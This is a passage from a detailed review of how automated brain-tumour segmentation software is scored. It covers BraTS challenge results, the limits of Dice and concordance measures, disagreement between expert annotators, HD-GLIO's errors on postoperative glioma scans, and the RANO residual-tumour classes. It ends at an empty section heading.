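### BraTS scores in 2024 and 2025

The BraTS organisers have adopted several of these fixes. In 2025 they scored regions by lesion-wise Dice and by lesion-wise surface Dice with a 1 mm tolerance. They rank the entries on each patient, measure and region, then average the ranks. This keeps one very bad result from ruining an entry's overall rank, but ranks only compare entries with each other, so the winner can still be poor at small lesions.

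In the 2024 round on treated adult gliomas, the best lesion-wise Dice for enhancing tumour on the public validation leaderboard was 0.763, over 188 scans. Bouget and colleagues got 0.798 on the 1,316 BraTS scans in their own dataset and call this on a par with the best entries. But their average leaves out pieces under 75 voxels and patients with no enhancing tumour, so the two figures are weak evidence of which software is better. They acknowledge that a direct comparison isn't possible without the hidden test scans.

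Capellán-Martín and colleagues report 2025 results from hidden test sets and describe their entries as comparable to the top-ranked ones. Their scores for enhancing tumour varied widely between diseases.

| BraTS 2025 task | Lesion-wise Dice | Lesion-wise surface Dice (1 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningioma before surgery | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| Children's brain tumours | 0.672 | 0.714 |
| Brain metastases | 0.544 | 0.606 |

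The table allows a rough test of the size explanation. If the low scores for metastases came mainly from boundary errors under 1 mm, the surface score would be close to 1, because its tolerance covers errors of that size. It is only 0.06 higher than Dice, so most of the loss must come from larger boundary errors or from missed or falsely detected lesions. Here the score-based view is largely right that a low score indicates real error.

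Capellán-Martín and colleagues did not enter the adult glioma task. The newest overlap scores for enhancing tumour in treated adult gliomas are the 0.74 to 0.78 that Torrejón and colleagues reported in 2026. These are close to the best 2024 result, although Torrejón and colleagues scored all the enhancing tumour in a scan together. Judged by these scores, progress has been slow.

### What a pass mark accepts

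A hospital might accept software only if it reaches a Dice of 0.7 for enhancing tumour. Under this rule, an outline 1 mm too small passes if a ball-shaped tumour is bigger than about 0.65 mL and fails if it is smaller. On the 33.5 mL tumour, the outline could be 3.7 mm too small all round, and leave out 15 mL of tumour, before it failed. The rule would reject the outline of the smallest ball, which leaves out 0.11 mL. *Review and recommendations on deformable image registration uncertainties for radiotherapy applications* also notes that Dice depends strongly on volume, is insensitive for large structures and has no meaningful unit.

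The rule works a little better on data from real hospitals. The software of Bouget and colleagues would just pass overall, with a Dice score of 0.70. It would pass on the BraTS scans (0.80) and fail on those from St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim (0.62) and from Gothenburg (0.47). The average remnant was about 15 mL in the BraTS scans, 6 mL in Trondheim and 4 mL in Gothenburg, so the rule largely sorts hospitals by the size of their patients' remnants. The BraTS scans also include later follow-ups, when the blood from surgery has cleared. But the software detected a remnant in only 77% of the Gothenburg patients who had one, against 98% in the BraTS scans. The rule would be right to stop the Gothenburg hospital from relying on the software, though the detection rate is a much clearer reason than the Dice score.

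Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) set the bar far lower in *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, where they call a Dice of 0.3 or more "acceptable detection", 0.5 "good" and 0.7 "excellent". These labels make more sense given their task, which is to predict where a tumour would enhance from scans taken without contrast agent. Their software is meant to flag patients who should have a contrast scan, so it has to find the right lesion in roughly the right place. They chose 0.3 as a rule of thumb because they considered the predicted location clinically unreliable below it, and the cut-off also keeps a few voxels that overlap by chance from counting as a detection.

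Of their 992 test scans with enhancing tumour, 77% reached an overlap score of 0.3, 68% reached 0.5 and 50% reached 0.7. They attributed 105 of 260 failures to lesions under 0.5 mL, 100 to unusual enhancement, and most of the rest to false alarms and postoperative changes. Small size was therefore the most common cause of failure even with a threshold of 0.3, which a 0.18 mL ball outlined 1 mm too small would easily exceed.

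It is possible to work out what each cut-off guarantees about volume. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two outlines, so if an outline has a Dice of $D$, then

$$\frac{\text{smaller volume}}{\text{larger volume}}\ \geq\ \frac{D}{2-D}$$

At a Dice score of 0.7, the smaller of the predicted and reference volumes is at least 54% of the larger, so the software could report a 1 mL remnant as 0.54 to 1.86 mL. At 0.3, the range is 0.18 to 5.7 mL. A segmentation with a Dice of 0.3 may show a radiologist where to look, but it is too inaccurate for measuring a tumour.

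Even a mediocre score can be useful, because the same formula limits how large the reference volume can be for a given outline. In the surgeon's case, the software outlined 0.4 mL and its average Dice was 0.6. If this outline also scored 0.6, the reference volume would be at most 0.93 mL. Both volumes are under the 1 mL limit, so the patient would be in the same RANO class with either one. But the surgeon knows only the average, and if the Dice on this scan were below 0.57, the reference volume could be over the limit.

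## Whether the software or the expert reference is wrong

Size and shape explain only part of the low scores on postoperative scans. For the rest, either the software outlined the wrong tissue or the expert who drew the reference did. If experts differ from one another as much as the software differs from them, a better network can't raise the score much, and a hospital that rejects software for scoring 0.5 is applying a standard its own radiologists don't meet. But if the software misses tumour that any radiologist would see, the low score is a good reason not to rely on it. Experts disagree a lot about where a remnant ends and whether a bright rim counts, but the software also makes mistakes that few radiologists would defend.

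### How well experts agree about remnants

Visser, Muller and colleagues, in *Inter-rater agreement in glioma segmentations on longitudinal MRI* (2019), compared the outlines that four experts and four novices drew for 40 glioma patients, on scans from before surgery, after surgery and at progression. They measured overlap with a conformity index, which for two outlines is the shared volume divided by the volume covered by at least one. It runs lower than Dice, and an index of $J$ corresponds to a Dice of $2J/(1+J)$. For the enhancing tissue of the 20 patients with glioblastoma, the index was 0.79 before surgery (a Dice of roughly 0.88), 0.32 after surgery (roughly 0.48) and 0.65 at progression (roughly 0.79).

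Novices did about as well as experts on glioblastoma, so experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Small, fragmented remnants explained only part of the drop in agreement after surgery, and the software's scores follow the same pattern. The disagreement also affected estimates of how much tumour the operation had removed, the figure surgeons care about. In a typical patient, the middle half of the raters' estimates spanned 8.3 percentage points.

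An expert may also disagree with their own earlier outline. *Accurate MR Image Registration to Anatomical Reference Space for Diffuse Glioma* (Visser, Petr and colleagues, 2020) reports that a neurosurgeon with 20 years of experience repeated some outlines a year later without seeing the first ones. The repeated outlines matched the originals with a Dice of 0.87 for enhancing tumours before surgery and 0.48 after it. However, the study was testing programs that align different brains, so the surgeon looked at each patient's tumour and drew the matching area on a template of a healthy brain. The figures therefore include the difficulty of transferring a location from one brain to another, and a 2 mm slip lowers the Dice of a small remnant far more than that of a large tumour. Because of this, and because the figures come from only three patients, the 0.48 is weak evidence of how consistently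 an expert outlines a remnant on an ordinary scan.

Repeated volume measurements are closer to what a clinic does. *Progressive disease in glioblastoma* (2017) relies on earlier estimates, made with a semi-automatic method, of how much a volume must change between two outlines before one rater can call the change real. The thresholds were 35.2% for enhancing volume and 14.4% for the FLAIR region.

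In *Post-operative glioblastoma multiforme segmentation with uncertainty estimation* (Holtzman Gazit, Faran and colleagues, 2022), three experts annotated the same 10 scans of glioblastoma after surgery. The average Dice between them was 0.58 for enhancing tissue and 0.54 for the resection cavity, which one might expect to be easier. The enhancing label covered everything that enhanced, including the surface of the cavity, and left the treating physician to decide what was tumour. So the experts disagreed this much when they only had to mark the bright tissue, and any doubt about whether it was tumour would add to the disagreement.

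*Segmentation of pre- and posttreatment diffuse glioma tissue subregions including resection cavities* (Baig, Vidic and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest result for both experts and software. A second neuroradiologist independently outlined all 111 test scans. For enhancing tissue, the two human outlines had a mean Dice of 0.78 and a median of 0.87, while the network had a mean of 0.81 and a median of 0.86 against the reference. The differences were not statistically significant.

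That looks like a tie, but most of it comes from the easy scans. Over three-quarters of the test scans showed untreated tumours. On the posttreatment scans alone, the network's mean fell to 0.70, and Baig and colleagues' comparison with the second reader pools all the scans, so it doesn't show whether the humans fell as far. The treated patients in the whole dataset were also a median of 237 days past surgery, when most of the blood has long gone. (The newer networks that Torrejón and colleagues tested do slightly better on treated patients.)

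The comparison also leaves out the smallest regions, because Baig and colleagues scored only scans with at least 0.1 mL of the tissue in question. *Clinical Evaluation of a Fully-automatic Segmentation Method for Longitudinal Brain Tumor Volumetry* (2016) likewise excludes volumes under 0.09 mL when it compares outlines.

### What matching the experts proves

Software can agree with experts more closely than the experts agree with each other. The network of Holtzman Gazit and colleagues scored 0.68 for enhancing tissue on 70 test scans, compared with 0.58 between their annotators. The researchers treat 0.58 as an upper bound and suggest that a higher score may reflect a bias towards certain annotators. For brain metastases, *The University of California San Francisco Brain Metastases Stereotactic Radiosurgery (UCSF-BMSR) MRI* (2023) reports a median Dice of 0.89 for a network, slightly above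 the agreement between readers.

Bias towards an annotator is one explanation, but averaging could produce the same result. If each annotator places the edge of a remnant with an independent random error of about 1 mm (one standard deviation), two annotators differ by about 1.4 mm, because the variances of their errors add up. A network trained on hundreds of such outlines learns something close to the average edge, so it differs from each annotator by only about 1 mm. It therefore agrees with each annotator better than they agree with each other, and it is closer to the true edge than any of them. When errors are random, a trained network can thus be better than its reference, although *DeepEOR* (2022), which describes software for measuring how much glioma a surgeon has removed, holds that it can only be as good.

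Errors that the annotators share don't average out. Baig and colleagues' protocol leaves smooth, thin, linear enhancement along the cavity out of the tumour label. If two readers and a network all follow this rule, they will agree perfectly about such a line and have a high Dice score, but going by the series from Bette and colleagues, they will be wrong up to a third of the time. If they all count every bright line as tumour instead, their agreement and Dice score will also be high, but they will be wrong at least two-thirds of the time.

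Experts can also agree because they start from the same draft. In *Deep Learning for Brain Tumor Segmentation in Radiosurgery* (2019), four experts outlined tumours by hand and then again starting from a network's outline. Their median agreement with a reference rose from 0.924 to 0.965. It rose even when the reference was entirely hand-drawn, so the increase was not only due to the network's influence on the reference. But agreement would also have risen if the network's outline had left out the same faint edge as the reference.

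Before surgery, a single expert's outline seems to be a fair substitute for a group's. *Glioblastoma Surgery Imaging–Reporting and Data System* (2021) compares two networks with the majority vote of eight raters on 20 patients, and their scores were within 1% of those against the single reference. Nobody has shown the same for tumour left after surgery, where experts' outlines overlap so poorly that a majority vote might leave very little tumour to score.

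To find out whether the software or the expert is right, someone would have to take tissue from the disputed voxels or wait for a later scan. Baig, Holtzman Gazit and their colleagues did neither, and tissue can also be hard to interpret. In *Intraoperative in vivo confocal endomicroscopy of the glioma margin* (2024), four neuropathologists graded microscope images that surgeons had taken at the edges of gliomas during operations, and their agreement was only 48%. Four neurosurgeons reached 61% on the same images, and 83% when the scale had only two grades. Pathologists read stained tissue sections more reliably than these images, but the edge of a glioma is ambiguous even under a microscope.

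Later scans are more practical. In *Image Registration Improves Confidence and Accuracy of Image Interpretation* (2007), neuroradiologists judged from 100 pairs of scans whether a tumour had progressed. To establish the correct answers, they later reviewed the subsequent scans and the clinical record together, and agreed on 97 pairs. The same procedure could show whether a bright spot was tumour. It would be much less useful for finding the exact edge of a remnant on the day after surgery, because radiotherapy and chemotherapy change the tissue before the next scan.

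### HD-GLIO on 60 consecutive patients

The best evidence that the software makes real errors comes from an independent test of HD-GLIO, a free program built for glioma patients who have had surgery. In *Evaluation of the HD-GLIO Deep Learning Algorithm for Brain Tumour Segmentation*, Sørensen, Carlsen and colleagues (2023) ran it on 66 consecutive adults who had a follow-up scan at their Copenhagen hospital in July and August 2020. They excluded only the six patients with missing sequences, so the remaining 60 fairly represent a normal follow-up clinic. Most had glioblastoma or astrocytoma, and 88% had had both surgery and radiotherapy.

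A radiology resident and a neuroradiologist each outlined the scans separately, then agreed on a consensus outline. A senior neuroradiologist decided the hardest cases. Because HD-GLIO doesn't use earlier scans or the patient's history, the readers marked any enhancement that looked like it could be tumour, even if the history might have ruled it out.

HD-GLIO did well on large tumours. For the 13 patients with more than 1 mL of enhancing tumour (counting tissue marked by either the software or the expert reference), the median Dice was 0.86, close to the 0.89 to 0.91 that the program's developers had reported. For the 18 patients with less than 1 mL, the median was 0.00. The median over all 31 patients was 0.40.

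The arithmetic of small regions can't explain a median of zero. In 12 of those 18 patients, only the software or only the radiologists had marked any tumour. The software marked tumour in 7 of the 36 patients in whom the radiologists saw no enhancing tumour, and it found none in 5 of the 24 in whom they did. The disputed regions were tiny, averaging 0.22 mL with a maximum of 0.93 mL.

The developers' higher scores came partly from different patients. In the larger of their two test sets, every patient had a confirmed first progression of glioblastoma, so there was usually a lot of tumour to find. The newer software of Bouget and colleagues does better on remnants under 1 mL, with a mean score of 0.48, but that average excludes false alarms such as the seven HD-GLIO produced.

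Sørensen and colleagues then checked each lesion in the 31 patients with an outline. The software's lesions all matched those in the outline in only five patients. The software missed one or more lesions in 15 patients and marked something that wasn't tumour in nine.

| Error by HD-GLIO | Kind of tissue | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Punctate lesions (single bright dots) | 5 |
| Missed | Faint, diffuse enhancement | 4 |
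| Missed | Lesions of uneven brightness on T1 | 3 |
| Missed | Lesions within scarred areas | 3 |
| Falsely marked | Thickened dura or enhancing inner membranes of the brain | 3 |
| Falsely marked | Scar tissue | 3 |
| Falsely marked | Choroid plexus | 2 |
| Falsely marked | A junction of blood vessels | 1 |

Some of these are plain mistakes. The choroid plexus, the tissue that makes the fluid in the brain's ventricles, brightens after contrast in healthy people and sits in a known place, so a radiologist would hardly ever take it for tumour. The dura, the tough membrane around the brain, often thickens and brightens after surgery. Scar tissue is different because it appears in the table three times as a place where the software missed tumour and three times as something the software mistook for tumour, which is what one would expect if nobody could reliably tell scar from tumour on these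 scans.

The radiologists made errors too. In one patient they marked two blood vessels as tumour, which HD-GLIO correctly left out. In another, they missed a small lesion around a vessel that HD-GLIO found. In two more, they couldn't decide whether the software's extra lesion was real. The software made many more errors, but the same team drew the reference and judged the disagreements, without tissue samples to check against, so this count may understate the radiologists' errors. I would be surprised if that bias accounted for most of the difference, given how ordinary many of the software's false marks were.

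### Why the volumes still agreed almost perfectly

Sørensen and colleagues also compared the volumes, and here the agreement for enhancing tumour looks nearly perfect. The concordance correlation coefficient was 0.997, where 1 means that the two volumes are identical in every patient. If $x$ is the radiologists' volume and $y$ the software's, the coefficient is

$$\rho_c = 1-\frac{\text{mean of }(x-y)^2}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

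where $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances of the volumes across patients and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. The top of the fraction measures how far the two sides differ, and the bottom mostly measures how much the patients differ from each other. A few very large tumours make the bottom enormous, and the coefficient then comes out close to 1 whatever happens to the small ones.

For example, five patients might have tumours of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 100 mL. If the software measures the 100 mL tumour exactly and misses the other four completely, the coefficient is above 0.999, but it falls to 0 when that patient is excluded.

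The Copenhagen data had a tumour like that. One patient's 103 mL made up 44% of all the enhancing volume in the study, while the 12 one-sided patients together contributed 1.1%. The coefficient also ranked the two tissues in the wrong order, with a lower concordance for the FLAIR region (0.922) than for the enhancing tumour, although the FLAIR region's median Dice was almost twice as high (0.79 against 0.40). The same effect probably makes the agreement between the eight raters in Amsterdam look better than it was. Their postoperative volumes had an intraclass correlation, a closely related measure, of 0.92, although their outlines barely overlapped.

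The limits of agreement are easier to interpret because they are in millilitres. They give the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two methods, and for enhancing tumour they were 0.04 ± 2.81 mL. An error of 2.8 mL matters little for a tumour of 103 mL but would make the measurement of a 0.5 mL remnant useless. The limits don't describe small remnants well either, though, because they assume that errors are about the same size whatever the tumour's volume. In the 18 patients with less than 1 mL, everything marked by either method came to less than 1 mL, so the two volumes can't have differed by more than that.

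Sørensen and colleagues suggest that missed small lesions may not matter much for following a tumour over time, as long as the radiologist knows about them and reports them. That condition matters more here than the lesions' volume, because a radiologist who relied on the software alone would not have known about them.

### Faint enhancement in children

Treatment makes remnants harder to read, but faint tissue is also hard to read in untreated tumours. Piffer, Buchner and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency in pediatric brain tumor segmentation*, trained a network only on pre-treatment scans of children's tumours in Zurich. On 53 test patients it averaged 0.85 for the whole tumour and 0.75 for enhancing tumour. It did well where the enhancement was bright and worse where it was mild. When it scored low, it had either marked a few voxels where the reference had none or missed mild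 enhancement that the reference included.

Two radiologists also outlined the tumours of 20 of the children twice, which allows a comparison that the adult studies lack. The table gives median Dice scores for enhancing tumour.

| Tumour type | Software | Same radiologist, twice | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medulloblastoma | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Ependymoma | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| High-grade or diffuse midline glioma | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
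| Low-grade glioma | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Other | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

In high-grade glioma the software scored badly, but so did the radiologists, even against their own earlier outlines. In ependymoma the radiologists agreed moderately well but the software's median was zero, which looks like real software error. Any single row is weak evidence, because 20 children in five groups is about four per group, and the test set had only six ependymomas. The third row shows the problem, since the radiologists apparently agreed with each other better than with their own earlier outlines.

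The team also tried the top-ranked networks from the 2023 and 2024 BraTS children's challenges on these scans. They did poorly on every tumour type and often marked the ventricles instead of the tumour, an error that disagreement between experts cannot explain.

The references also had visible faults. Annotators usually draw on one stack of slices, and when Piffer and colleagues looked at the annotators' outlines from the side, they found scattered, stepped voxels that made a shape like a Christmas tree. Real tumours don't have such edges, so a network that draws a smooth surface there gets a lower Dice score even though its outline is more plausible than the reference.

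### Whether experts prefer the outlines that score higher

If the reference can be wrong, one alternative is to show the software's outline to experts and ask whether they would use it. Eight specialists at three American academic centres graded a network's outlines of the FLAIR region on 60 postoperative glioblastoma scans, with four of them grading each scan from 1 (not acceptable) to 4 (acceptable without changes). The average grade was only weakly related to the Dice score, with a rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 means the two put the scans in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. The Hausdorff distance was more closely related to the grades, at 0.51, perhaps because a stray piece far from the tumour bothers experts more than a slightly shifted edge.

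The specialists also didn't agree much with each other, scoring 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When six of them graded some scans again, most repeated their own grades closely, so most seem to have had a fairly stable standard that differed from the others'. They disagreed most about tumours with diffuse edges, uneven brightness or several lesions, and they agreed when the edges were clear or when the software had marked something plainly separate from the tumour. They graded the FLAIR region, which is larger and vaguer than enhancing tumour, so the correlation might be higher for enhancing tumour.

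Ratings and Dice scores do agree on large differences between regions. In the Zurich study, two experts gave the network's outlines average grades of about 3.5 out of 4 for the region that is bright on T2, 3.1 for enhancing tumour and 2 for cysts, and the Dice scores (0.85, 0.75 and 0.26) follow the same order. A very low average Dice score is therefore a warning about a region, but a difference of 0.1 between two patients' scores is a poor guide to which outline a radiologist would prefer.

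Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation*, ran a stricter test with TUM-SAM, a program that finds brain metastases with one network and refines their outlines with another. Three physicians compared pairs of outlines of the same metastasis without knowing who or what had drawn them, and none judged their own. They preferred the software's outline to a colleague's in 81 to 87% of comparisons. After a statistical adjustment for differences between raters and patients, the estimated probability of preferring the software's outline was only 55 to 56%. Part of that drop probably comes from a penalty in the method that pulls every estimate towards an even split, so the true preference may lie between the two sets of figures.

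The physicians compared only metastases that the software and all the physicians had found, and Han and colleagues had already excluded anything less than 5 mm across. Missed lesions and false detections therefore couldn't count against the software. The result is good evidence that the software outlines metastases as well as a physician does, but it provides no evidence about detection.

Han and colleagues' detection figures are more useful for deciding whether the software or the reference is wrong. Measured against one physician's outlines on 105 patients, the software found 94% of the metastases and marked 0.89 false ones per scan. Measured against every lesion that either that physician or a second one had marked, it found 85.6% and marked 0.35 false ones per scan. So about three in five of its apparent false lesions were ones the second physician had also drawn. Scored against the first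 physician, the second would have had 0.84 false lesions per scan. Han and colleagues say that such figures measure agreement, not correctness, and a region that both the software and the second physician marked as a metastasis could still be a vessel.

### Telling a disputed edge from a missed or invented lesion

The first thing to check is whether the two outlines touch. If they overlap and differ only along the border, experts would probably differ there too, and the gap is worth comparing with the gap between two experts on the same kind of scan. If one side has drawn a separate lesion where the other has drawn nothing, either one has missed a lesion or the other has marked one that isn't there, and expert disagreement about edges doesn't explain the difference. A Dice score of 0 can result from a missed tumour, a false one or a thin rim drawn one voxel off, so telling them apart requires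 looking at the images.

When the software marks a lesion that the expert reference lacks, the anatomy often shows which is wrong. A vessel continues as a tube through neighbouring slices, the choroid plexus lies in the ventricles, and the dura follows the inside of the skull. Blood may already be bright on the T1 scan taken before contrast. If the spot is none of these, the best quick test is a second reader who hasn't seen the software's outline, because one reader alone will probably miss many real candidates, judging by the figures from Han and colleagues.

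When the software leaves out a lesion, the lesion's brightness is the main clue to whether the software is wrong. HD-GLIO missed dots, faint patches and enhancement inside scar, and segmentation in children was also weakest on faint enhancement. If a radiologist sees one of these and the software marks nothing, the missing mark is poor evidence that nothing is there. Errors in the reference tend to show up in the side views as stepped or scattered voxels.

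Hospitals that collect several outlines per scan can check their references more systematically. *Turning Noise into Signal* (2025) describes a profile of four measures of disagreement between raters. Hospitals can use it to flag scans with unusual patterns and to show the raters how they differ before they meet to agree on a reference. For example, a large difference in volume with a small difference in position would suggest that the raters disagree about how far the tumour extends.

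Two radiologists can agree to the millimetre on the edges of a bright line along the wall of a surgical cavity and still produce tumour outlines that don't overlap, because one calls the line tumour and the other calls it a reaction to surgery. The software's outline can then match one radiologist's perfectly and score zero against the other's. Only a tissue sample or a later scan can show which radiologist was right.

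## Residual tumour after surgery

Disagreement about a bright line on the cavity wall matters because doctors use the volume of enhancing tumour on the early scan to estimate how long a patient with glioblastoma is likely to live, and researchers use it to sort patients in clinical trials. Both uses rely on cut-offs in millilitres. A surgeon considering a second operation also needs to know exactly where the remaining tumour is.

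### The RANO classes

In *Prognostic validation of a new classification system for extent of resection*, Karschnia, Young and colleagues (2022) built the current RANO classes from the records of 1,021 patients at seven centres in Europe and the United States. Earlier studies had described operations inconsistently, often by the percentage of tumour removed. Removing 95% leaves 3 mL of a 60 mL tumour but only 0.5 mL of a 10 mL one. *Reconciling Extent of Resection and Residual Tumor Volume in Glioblastoma* (2026) describes the shift to objective volume categories as a major advance.

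The table lists the classes and the median survival in months for each, both in the RANO group's cohort and in Johnstad and colleagues' study of 470 consecutive patients from Norway and Sweden. Non-enhancing tumour here means the FLAIR abnormality beyond the enhancing edge.

| Class | Enhancing tumour left | Non-enhancing tumour left | Survival, RANO cohort | Survival, Norway and Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
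| 1, supramaximal | None | Up to 5 mL | 29 | 16 |
| 2A, complete | None | Over 5 mL | 19 (all of class 2) | 15 (all of class 2) |
| 2B, near total | Up to 1 mL | Any | | |
| 3A, subtotal | Over 1 mL, up to 5 mL | Any | 16 (all of class 3) | 11 (all of class 3) |
| 3B, partial | Over 5 mL | Any | | |
| 4, biopsy only | Not reduced | Not reduced | 10 | 6 |

Survival falls with each successive class in both cohorts, but the Norwegian and Swedish patients died sooner, and their survival differed less between classes. Johnstad and colleagues suspect that the RANO centres selected their patients, since each contributed only about seven a year. The two Scandinavian hospitals treat everyone with glioblastoma in their regions, and 27% of their patients had only a biopsy, compared with 10% in the RANO cohort.

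After adjustment for age, general condition and other factors, class 3 patients in Norway and Sweden had a 32% higher death rate than class 2 patients, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Among the 212 patients who started standard chemoradiotherapy, the death rate was 27% higher in class 3 (p = 0.0024). A smaller difference in fewer patients shouldn't normally give stronger evidence. Johnstad and colleagues grouped the statistical errors by hospital, which is unreliable with only two hospitals, so neither p-value deserves much weight.

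The classes also don't show that removing more tumour lengthens life. Thirty-five patients reached class 1 although their surgeons aimed to remove only the enhancing tumour. Their tumours had a median volume of 6 mL before surgery, compared with 30 mL for the whole cohort, so a small tumour near the surface may explain both the clean scan and the longer survival.

Researchers also disagree about whether 1 mL is the right threshold. Among 744 patients in the RANO cohort who had the same chemoradiotherapy, median survival was 20 months after complete removal of the enhancing tumour, 17 after near total removal and 16 after anything less. The advantage disappeared when Karschnia and colleagues excluded patients whose surgeons had also removed most of the non-enhancing tumour, which is why class 2 includes remnants of up to 1 mL. But in a later pooled analysis, *Prognostic revalidation of RANO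 categories for extent of resection in glioblastoma* (2025), complete removal was, by Johnstad and colleagues' summary, the only result short of class 1 that differed significantly from subtotal resection and biopsy. If the pooled analysis is right, the threshold that matters for survival is closer to zero, where software is least reliable.

### Second operations

RANO's cut-offs do not determine when to operate again. In the Düsseldorf series of second operations, Jeising and colleagues based the decision on whether they could reach the remaining tumour safely and how well the patient was, with no volume threshold. Nine of their 37 glioblastoma patients were already in RANO class 1 or 2B after the first operation.

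The second operation reduced the mean enhancing remnant from 2.7 to 0.4 mL. Five of the 46 patients had complications, and four needed another operation under general anaesthesia. Nobody died within 30 days. Among the newly diagnosed glioblastoma patients, median survival was 13.8 months for those who reached class 1 and 8.0 months for those in class 2B, but the series has no comparison group of similar patients without a second operation.

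Such decisions could come up often. Jeising and colleagues cite a British audit in which surgeons believed they had removed all the enhancing tumour in more than 80% of cases, but early MRI confirmed this in fewer than half. Software that finds real remnants could therefore help surgeons, but if nobody checks the scan, a false detection could needlessly expose a patient to a complication risk of about one in nine.

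### Three errors and two cut-offs

The table shows how three errors affect a patient's classification at RANO's 1 mL cut-off and at the 0.175 mL cut-off for complete resection.

| Reference | Software | Dice | Result at 1 mL | Result at 0.175 mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mL | 0.1 mL in the wrong place | 0 | Maximal (correct) | Complete (correct) |
| 1.2 mL | 0.9 mL, all inside the reference | 0.86 | Maximal (wrong) | Residual tumour (correct) |
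| No tumour | A false speck of 0.2 mL | 0 | Maximal (correct) | Residual tumour (wrong) |

The outline with the best Dice score is the only one of the three that misclassifies the patient at the 1 mL cut-off, but it would be the most useful for a second operation because it shows the surgeon where most of the tumour is. The misplaced 0.1 mL remnant gives the right class at both cut-offs but would direct the surgeon to the wrong part of the brain.

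Suppose the true volume is $v$, the software's volume is $\hat v$, and a patient is classed as having residual tumour when the volume is above a cut-off $c$. The software misclassifies the patient exactly when $c$ lies between $v$ and $\hat v$. It can therefore miss residual tumour only when its outline is too small, and report it falsely only when its outline is too large. How often these errors happen depends on how many patients have remnants near the cut-off.

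Few patients are near the 1 mL cut-off. In Johnstad and colleagues' data, three-quarters of class 2 patients had 0.4 mL or less of enhancing tumour left, and three-quarters of class 3 patients had at least 2.1 mL. About 77 of the 343 patients who had a resection (22%) were between those volumes, so a moderate error would seldom move a patient across the cut-off. Small errors matter more at the 0.175 mL cut-off, because more than a third of the 343 had no measurable enhancing tumour, and a false region of 0.175 mL would misclassify any of them.

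### Software at the 1 mL cut-off

Luque and colleagues had outlines for only 122 of their Oslo training scans, so they trained two networks side by side and had each learn from the other's outlines on scans that no expert had labelled. They tested the result on 248 early postoperative scans from another Norwegian hospital.

The mean Dice score was 0.52 in patients whose reference contained tumour, slightly above the score of about 0.48 between experts in Visser and colleagues' study. Over all 248 scans the mean was 0.36, because the reference was empty in 31% of them and Luque and colleagues scored every such scan as zero, even when the software correctly drew nothing.

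The software still put most patients in the right class. At the 1 mL threshold, 90% of the patients it classed as submaximal were submaximal (precision 0.90), and it found 87% of all submaximal patients (recall 0.87). Since 54% of the 248 patients had more than 1 mL of residual tumour in the reference, it must have missed about 17 submaximal resections and falsely reported about 13, for about 30 errors in all.

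The software classified remnants much more accurately than it measured their volume. The average remnant was 4.40 mL in the references and 2.63 mL in the software's outlines. If the software had always found 60% of the tumour, it would have misclassified only remnants between the 1 mL cut-off and 1.7 mL. The actual shortfall varied, and some misclassified remnants were larger than 1.7 mL, but none reached 4 mL. The software missed the most volume in large remnants, but its measurements of them still stayed above the cut-off.

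The 13 or so false reports had a different cause. These patients apparently had less than 0.5 mL of tumour in the reference, so the software must have wrongly marked more than 0.5 mL as tumour. (Luque and colleagues give 0.5 mL as the predicted volume, which can't be right, since a prediction under 1 mL would have counted as maximal.) Clinicians who reviewed example outlines found that the software's main error was marking blood as tumour, especially on thick-slice scans where the plain and contrast T1 images didn't line up well.

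Luque and colleagues also had three clinicians rate 17 of the software's outlines and the 17 matching references, without telling them which was which. The software's outlines averaged 3.16 out of 5 and the references 3.18. The clinicians hardly agreed, and 13 of the software's outlines and 10 of the references got a 1 or 2 from at least one of them. Overall, they found the software's outlines about as unsatisfactory as the expert's.

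### Whether the software predicts survival as well as clinicians do

Luque and colleagues compared how the clinicians' and the software's classes related to survival in 462 other patients from Oslo. Median survival was 14.8 months after maximal resection and 11.2 months after submaximal resection when clinicians classified the surgery, and 16.6 and 10.3 months when the software did. Survival did not differ significantly between the two maximal groups (p = 0.93) or the two submaximal groups (p = 0.41). Luque and colleagues concluded that the software's classes had at least the same prognostic value as the clinicians'.

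The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a large p-value can also mean that the study was too small or too noisy to detect a difference. To show equivalence, researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. *Glioblastoma Surgery Imaging–Reporting and Data System* did this for preoperative estimates of how much tumour surgeons could expect to leave. The automated and manual estimates differed by 0.2 mL, well within the 2 mL margin, but a margin that wide would be no use at a 1 mL cut-off. Luque and colleagues set no margin. The medians of their two maximal groups are 1.8 months apart, half the 3.6 months between the clinicians' own classes, so they might well have failed to show equivalence within a strict margin.

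The compared groups also share most of their patients. Based on the precision and recall, about 256 of the roughly 298 patients in the software's submaximal group were also in the clinicians' group. The usual test for comparing survival curves assumes that no patient is in both groups. When the groups overlap, the test overestimates the random variation between them, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

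The Oslo labels are also a problem because they didn't follow the 1 mL rule. A patient counted as submaximal if the radiology report mentioned any enhancing tumour. A patient with 0.3 mL left would be submaximal by the report and maximal by the software, even if the software measured the remnant perfectly. At the other hospital, 69% of patients had some tumour in the reference and 54% had more than 1 mL, so the two rules would disagree on about 15% of patients there.

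This mismatch probably explains some of the lower accuracy in Oslo, where precision was 0.86 and recall 0.78. (The abstract gives the precision as 0.72, which doesn't fit the combined score reported with it.) The mismatch also offers another explanation for the wider survival gap between the software's classes, 6.3 months against 3.6. The 1 mL cut-off may separate patients better than the presence of any tumour does, whoever measures the volume. The sizes of the datasets also suggest that most of the unlabelled training scans came from these same 462 patients. The networks never saw the labels, but the Oslo result is still a weaker test than the one at the other hospital.

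### Software at the 0.175 mL cut-off

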